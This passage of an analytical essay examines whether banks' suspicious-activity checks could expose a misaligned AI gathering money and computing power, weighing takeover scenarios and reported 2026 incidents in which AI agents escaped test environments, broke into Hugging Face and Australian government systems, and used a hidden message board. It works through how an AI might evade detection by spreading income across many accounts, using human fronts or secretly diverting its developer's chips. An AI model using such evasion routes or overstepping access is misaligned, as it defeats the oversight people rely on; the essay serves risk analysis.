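A small team could read 13 reports a day and might find the nine, even though more than 99 percent would be false alarms. It could not read 658 a day carefully. Banks might well use the term too freely, because regulators punish them much more often for failing to file reports than for filing unnecessary ones.

Wider reporting would also reduce privacy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that all 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's database should have required a warrant. Reports about AI agents could be more intrusive than ordinary ones, because an investigator would need to read what the user had told the agent to find out whether it had exceeded its instructions. People tell their agents about their health, families and work as well as their money.

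Some innocent customers would lose their accounts. A bank can close an account without proving anything, and doing so may cost it less than investigating. GAO found that some of the 11 banks it studied limited higher-risk activities to manage their compliance costs. If regulators treated agents as a sign of danger, banks might drop customers who rely on agents for the same reason, including people who find it hard to manage their money without help. These customers could not find out whether the bank had filed a report, and would have little chance to correct a mistake.

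## Whether acquisition is the most visible stage

The hopeful claim about financial checks is that a misaligned AI would be easiest to catch while it was gathering money, accounts and computing capacity. Anyone defending that claim would need five premises:

1. The AI's plan needs more resources than the AI already has.
2. The AI has to obtain them through firms that watch their customers.
3. Those firms would flag the activity with a useful probability.
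4. A flag would lead to recognition, or would cost the AI something that mattered to its plan.
5. The other stages of the plan would be harder to notice while there was still time to act.

Nobody appears to have published a defense of the argument in this form. Writers on AI takeover discuss parts of it, mostly while arguing about something else.

Each premise can be likely while the whole argument remains doubtful. If a defender gave premises 1 to 4 an 80 percent chance each, assuming in each case that the earlier ones held, the chance that all four held would be:

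0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

The checks could be useful even without premise 5, which supports only the stronger claim that acquisition is the *most* visible stage. The premise also needs the condition about time. An AI that openly attacked a country would be far more visible than one that opened a bank account, but the warning would come too late.

### Whether the AI needs more than it has

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, the AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky explains why an AI might want resources of its own. He imagines AI systems with roughly human abilities working together to overthrow humanity. If most of them ran in a few places, people could attack those places or shut them down. The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property they controlled where they could safely run servers, do research and make plans.

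The same essay gives a reason to doubt that they would have to buy much. Karnofsky estimates how many copies of the first human-level AI its developer could run with the computing power that had trained it. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

In Karnofsky's simplified illustration, the developer could run about 300 million copies of its AI for a year. Even if this figure is a thousand times too high, there would be enough computing power for 300,000 copies, and someone other than the AI would already have paid for it. Karnofsky also expects companies to keep running huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable, and perhaps to let them control robots and weapons. An AI in that position might only have to wait for people to give it more resources.

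A defender of the premise could reply that the developer can switch off its own machines, so an AI that expected to be discovered would have a strong reason to get resources elsewhere. Karnofsky thinks AIs might avoid being switched off by appearing to work for the company, and then the company's own servers could be their headquarters. The premise therefore depends on how well an AI could deceive its developer. It also depends on how far ahead the AI plans, since an AI that cared only about finishing today's task would gain little from income that arrived next month.

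### Whether it has to deal with watched firms

The closest thing to published support for the hopeful claim is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change its environment. They expect capabilities to keep growing, but they are much more optimistic than most writers on superintelligence about preventing capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

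Their reason is that a system would have to perform reliably in less important work long before any organisation let it make consequential decisions. They imagine someone sending a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it tried to steal them, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They add that existing controls on important decisions, including financial controls, "create multiple layers of protection" against catastrophic misalignment. They seem to value these controls mainly as barriers, and do not discuss whether a bank's flag would reveal an AI.

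Using reliability as the test requires measuring it. According to Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor later helped write a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that usually gives the right answer can still behave badly when it gets stuck.

An AI might also gain power without earning it, by taking resources that nobody had granted it. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In updates to its first disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used login details exposed on the internet to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data. Taking over these accounts was resource acquisition, but OpenAI describes no payment for them that a bank could have flagged.

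Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an actual attempt by a model to get money. During a hacking exercise, one of Anthropic's models needed a phone number to get an email address. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways to get money for one. All of them failed, which delayed the model until it found an email provider it could use without paying. Anthropic learned of the attempt from its own records, and its account does not mention a bank or payment company noticing anything.

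However, the resources agents can take for free may not be enough for a long plan. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access within days. An AI that needed thousands of machines for a year would have to keep replacing the ones their owners took back, and might find it easier to pay. Paying is also becoming easier. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) describes products from several traditional payment companies that let agents buy things for consumers through existing card networks and bank accounts. As these products spread, more AI purchases will pass through watched firms, though under the names of ordinary customers.

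### Whether a flag would come, and whether it would help

The main doubt about flags is whether they would catch plans that look normal. A plan that uses 50 accounts may be likely to trigger at least one flag, but only if the checks can detect that kind of plan. Karnofsky suggests that an AI's operation might look like a group of people renting servers for quantitative finance (trading based on mathematical models). Humans would officially own the headquarters, and he thinks this could make it very hard for the authorities to detect.

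The people involved are also a weakness in such a plan, as in any human front. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, recruitment could be slow and produce many witnesses. But their prediction covers only people who would lose by helping. Someone paid a good salary to sign contracts might reasonably think the job was in their interest.

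Even when a check correctly flags an AI, the people who see the flag may not recognise it as one. Those who do still need enough time and power to stop it, and published views differ sharply on whether they would have them. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover attempt but doubts that people could "nip it in the bud". He compares such an attempt to a civil war or revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. He expects the AIs mostly to behave well until they see such a chance.

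Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are more pessimistic. *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the book's online supplement, calls it "a dicey affair" to try to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs, and the chapter itself is titled "We'd Lose". Even if they are right about who would win, a bank could still notice the AI's payments, but the flag would have to come before the AI became superintelligent to be of much use.

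Narayanan and Kapoor assume a slower process in which systems first misbehave in small ways and people correct them. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they consider, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They still favour defences outside the AI system, partly because these also protect against human misuse, as bank checks do.

The disagreement is largely about how capable an AI would be when it first tried to acquire resources. The UK AI Security Institute's results by stage suggest that early attempts might come from systems that could not do much with the money, which supports the slower picture. But an AI that waited until it was highly capable would make no such attempts.

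### Four cases

Suppose an AI steals $40,000 from a company's bank account. The company will probably complain, so somebody is likely to flag the theft, but the flag may not hinder the AI much. Even if the authorities froze half of the money, as FinCEN's partners did in the fraud cases described earlier, the AI could steal again while the bank looked for a human thief.

Larger thefts are harder to hide. A theft of $40 million would attract far more attention than a small one, and investigators would be more likely to examine the computers used to carry it out, which could expose the AI. But freezing the money would achieve nothing if the AI had already spent it on computing capacity. An AI that broke into computers and used them directly would not need the money at all. Banks and payment companies would then have nothing to flag, so premise 2 would not hold.

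Suppose an AI earns its income honestly. A willing person owns a small software company, the AI does the work and the clients are satisfied. At $3 an hour each, eight AI chips cost about $207,000 a year, which a successful small company could afford. This case depends on premise 3, because the payments may look as ordinary to the bank as those of the freelance business in the earlier example.

Using 800 chips would cost the AI almost $21 million a year. The company would have large contracts and tax bills, and the cloud provider's sales staff might want to meet someone from it. More people would have reasons to ask questions, though the company could answer many of them truthfully. A bank would find it strange if the company grew to that size within three months, but might attribute the same growth over ten years to good management. The owner could expose the plan whether the company was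 large or small.

The argument fails at premise 1 if the AI uses only its developer's computers. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips and the AI secretly diverts 100 of them to its own work. At $3 per chip per hour, that computing time is worth $7,200 a day, but the AI never pays anyone, so even a bank with perfect checks could not detect the diversion, however large or fast it was.

The developer could still notice the AI's activity, as ROME's developers did after the firewall alerts. The more of the developer's computing capacity the AI used, the more likely it would be to disrupt other work. The chance of a warning would depend on the developer's own monitoring.

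The fourth AI needs a billion dollars within a year, or about $2.7 million a day. It could hardly avoid watched firms for long, unless it managed one enormous theft, which the victim would soon notice. Suppose it spreads the money over accounts that each receive $120,000 a year. It would need about 8,333 of them. If each account had only a 0.1 percent chance of being flagged during the year, and the accounts were independent, the chance of at least one flag would be:

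1 − 0.999⁸³³³ ≈ 99.98%

Banks would almost certainly flag at least one of the AI's accounts, and would flag about eight on average. Closing all eight would cost the AI roughly $1 million, a thousandth of its income. The plan would fail only if somebody connected those eight with the thousands of others. In the earlier example of a US bank report, 79 days could pass between a payment and the last replies to an investigator's request. If its income arrived at an even pace, the AI would have collected about $216 million by then.

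If the AI took ten years, it would need only 833 accounts at a time. Each would run for ten years at the same annual risk, so the total chance of a flag would be the same. Investigators would have ten times as long to work out what the flags had in common. But the smaller daily amounts might reduce each account's risk, and nobody has measured by how much.

Spending the money would give people a second chance to notice the AI. A billion dollars would rent about 38,000 chips for a year at $3 per chip per hour, and the AI would probably have to deal with the provider's sales team whether it had stolen the money or earned it honestly.

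### How long the 2026 intrusions went unnoticed

Premise 5 compares acquisition with the other stages. The best available evidence about an earlier stage comes from AI agents that got out of test environments in 2026. None of these incidents was mainly about money, and none appears to have been part of a long-term plan, but they show how long developers can take to discover that their own systems have done something unauthorised.

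OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a detailed timeline of the best-known case. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents found a way out and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and announced the intrusion on 16 July. An alert flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and OpenAI staff connected it with the intrusion the next day.

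Hugging Face had therefore identified an AI agent as the intruder before OpenAI knew whose agent it was. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details that its own investigation had uncovered, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. This is encouraging, because an outside company recognised that it was dealing with an AI. But a bank may have only a payment and a name, without the commands and files that a break-in leaves for investigators.

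Earlier signs had been available inside OpenAI for weeks. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service, and the agents then used the service as an unauthorised message board. In late May an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, fixed several weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, and the tests resumed.

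The outage supports the idea that heavy resource use is hard to hide. But the security team had received a flag and treated the problem as a security fault, so 69 days passed between the first message and the link to Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

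The second case took longer to discover. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent entered a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Its task, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the information, it took unauthorised steps and reached non-public files. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past runs that it began because of Hugging Face.

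OpenAI then took about another month to tell anyone in the Australian government. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the email came 84 days after the access. According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the email arrived on 10 September in a public inbox for security tips, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated the incident "low" in impact.

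The email said that an OpenAI model had done this, so nobody had to work out that an AI was involved, but the agency still handled it as a cybersecurity problem. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, nine days after the email, when a minister's office asked whether anyone had told the institute. A bank employee who received a similar message about an account might also pass it to the fraud team and consider the matter closed.

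First reports can also be wrong. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed login credentials. By the end of September, according to Anews, OpenAI was saying that the model had accessed some credentials and that its models had also entered systems at three other Australian agencies. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the company's response.

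In the third case, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which a model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest of the six runs dated from April. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

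| | Began | Developer learned of it | Delay | What led the developer to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | A security alert and contact with the victim |
| Medicare website | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | A review of past runs |
| Anthropic's earliest incidents | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days | A review of past tests |

Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so the longer delays do not mean that the evidence was hard to find. It had been in Anthropic's records for up to about three months, but nobody had looked for it. Without the discovery at Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI might not have looked when they did.

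Outsiders noticed less than the Hugging Face case alone would suggest. Anthropic reached two of its three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Services Australia seems to have learned of its incident from OpenAI. The quickest response came from PyPI, a public software library, which automatically removed a malicious program that one of Anthropic's models had uploaded. The program was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time. PyPI's check worked as a barrier, but its staff later learned from Anthropic what had happened.

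All these delays come from incidents that somebody eventually discovered, so they probably make discovery look faster than it is. If agents caused ten intrusions and developers found six of them after an average of 40 days, the published average would be 40 days even if the other four were never found. An AI trying to hide a long-term plan might also be harder to find than agents trying to pass a test.

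### Comparing the stages

The intrusions don't show that acquisition is easier to notice than what comes before it. A card company can decline a payment within moments, but in the earlier example a US bank could take 51 days to report a suspicious one and still meet its deadline. Developers took between nine days and nearly four months. These figures measure different things, and nobody has measured how long a financial firm would take to notice a misaligned AI.

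A developer can see much more than a bank, because it can have a record of everything an agent did and much of its reasoning. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent noted in its reasoning that the action was "arguably unauthorized", which is far clearer evidence than any payment could provide. Banks, however, routinely screen payments every day. In these incidents, developers had the better evidence but were not looking closely enough.

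OpenAI says it is spending far more computing power on automated monitoring of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic plans to expand continuous monitoring of its tests. If this works, the stages before acquisition could become the most visible. Premise 5 would then be false, which would be good news. OpenAI estimates that its new system would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face incident, but it improved its monitoring with that incident in mind, so the system may give less warning of behaviour that nobody has seen before.

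The agents' need to cooperate could also expose them. At OpenAI, they shared discoveries and divided up work through messages that people could read. Agents coordinating over the internet would need some channel too, and anyone who found it could learn about the whole group, whereas a bank account used by one agent would reveal much less.

Later stages might be visible but still hard to interpret. Karnofsky imagines an established AI headquarters that makes money, buys property and builds factories. Outsiders would see that AIs were seeking autonomy and accumulating resources, but he thinks "the full scale and nature of the threat could easily remain ambiguous". Governments might also hesitate to attack the headquarters by then. Stopping the AI would probably have been much easier when it was renting its first servers, even if the evidence was weaker.

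If a copy of a model escaped and ran on machines rented in someone else's name, its developer would have no record of its reasoning and no way to switch it off. The cloud provider and the bank that handled the rent might be the only firms able to see any of its activity. Acquisition could therefore be the most visible stage for an escaped copy, even if it is not for one still on its developer's computers.
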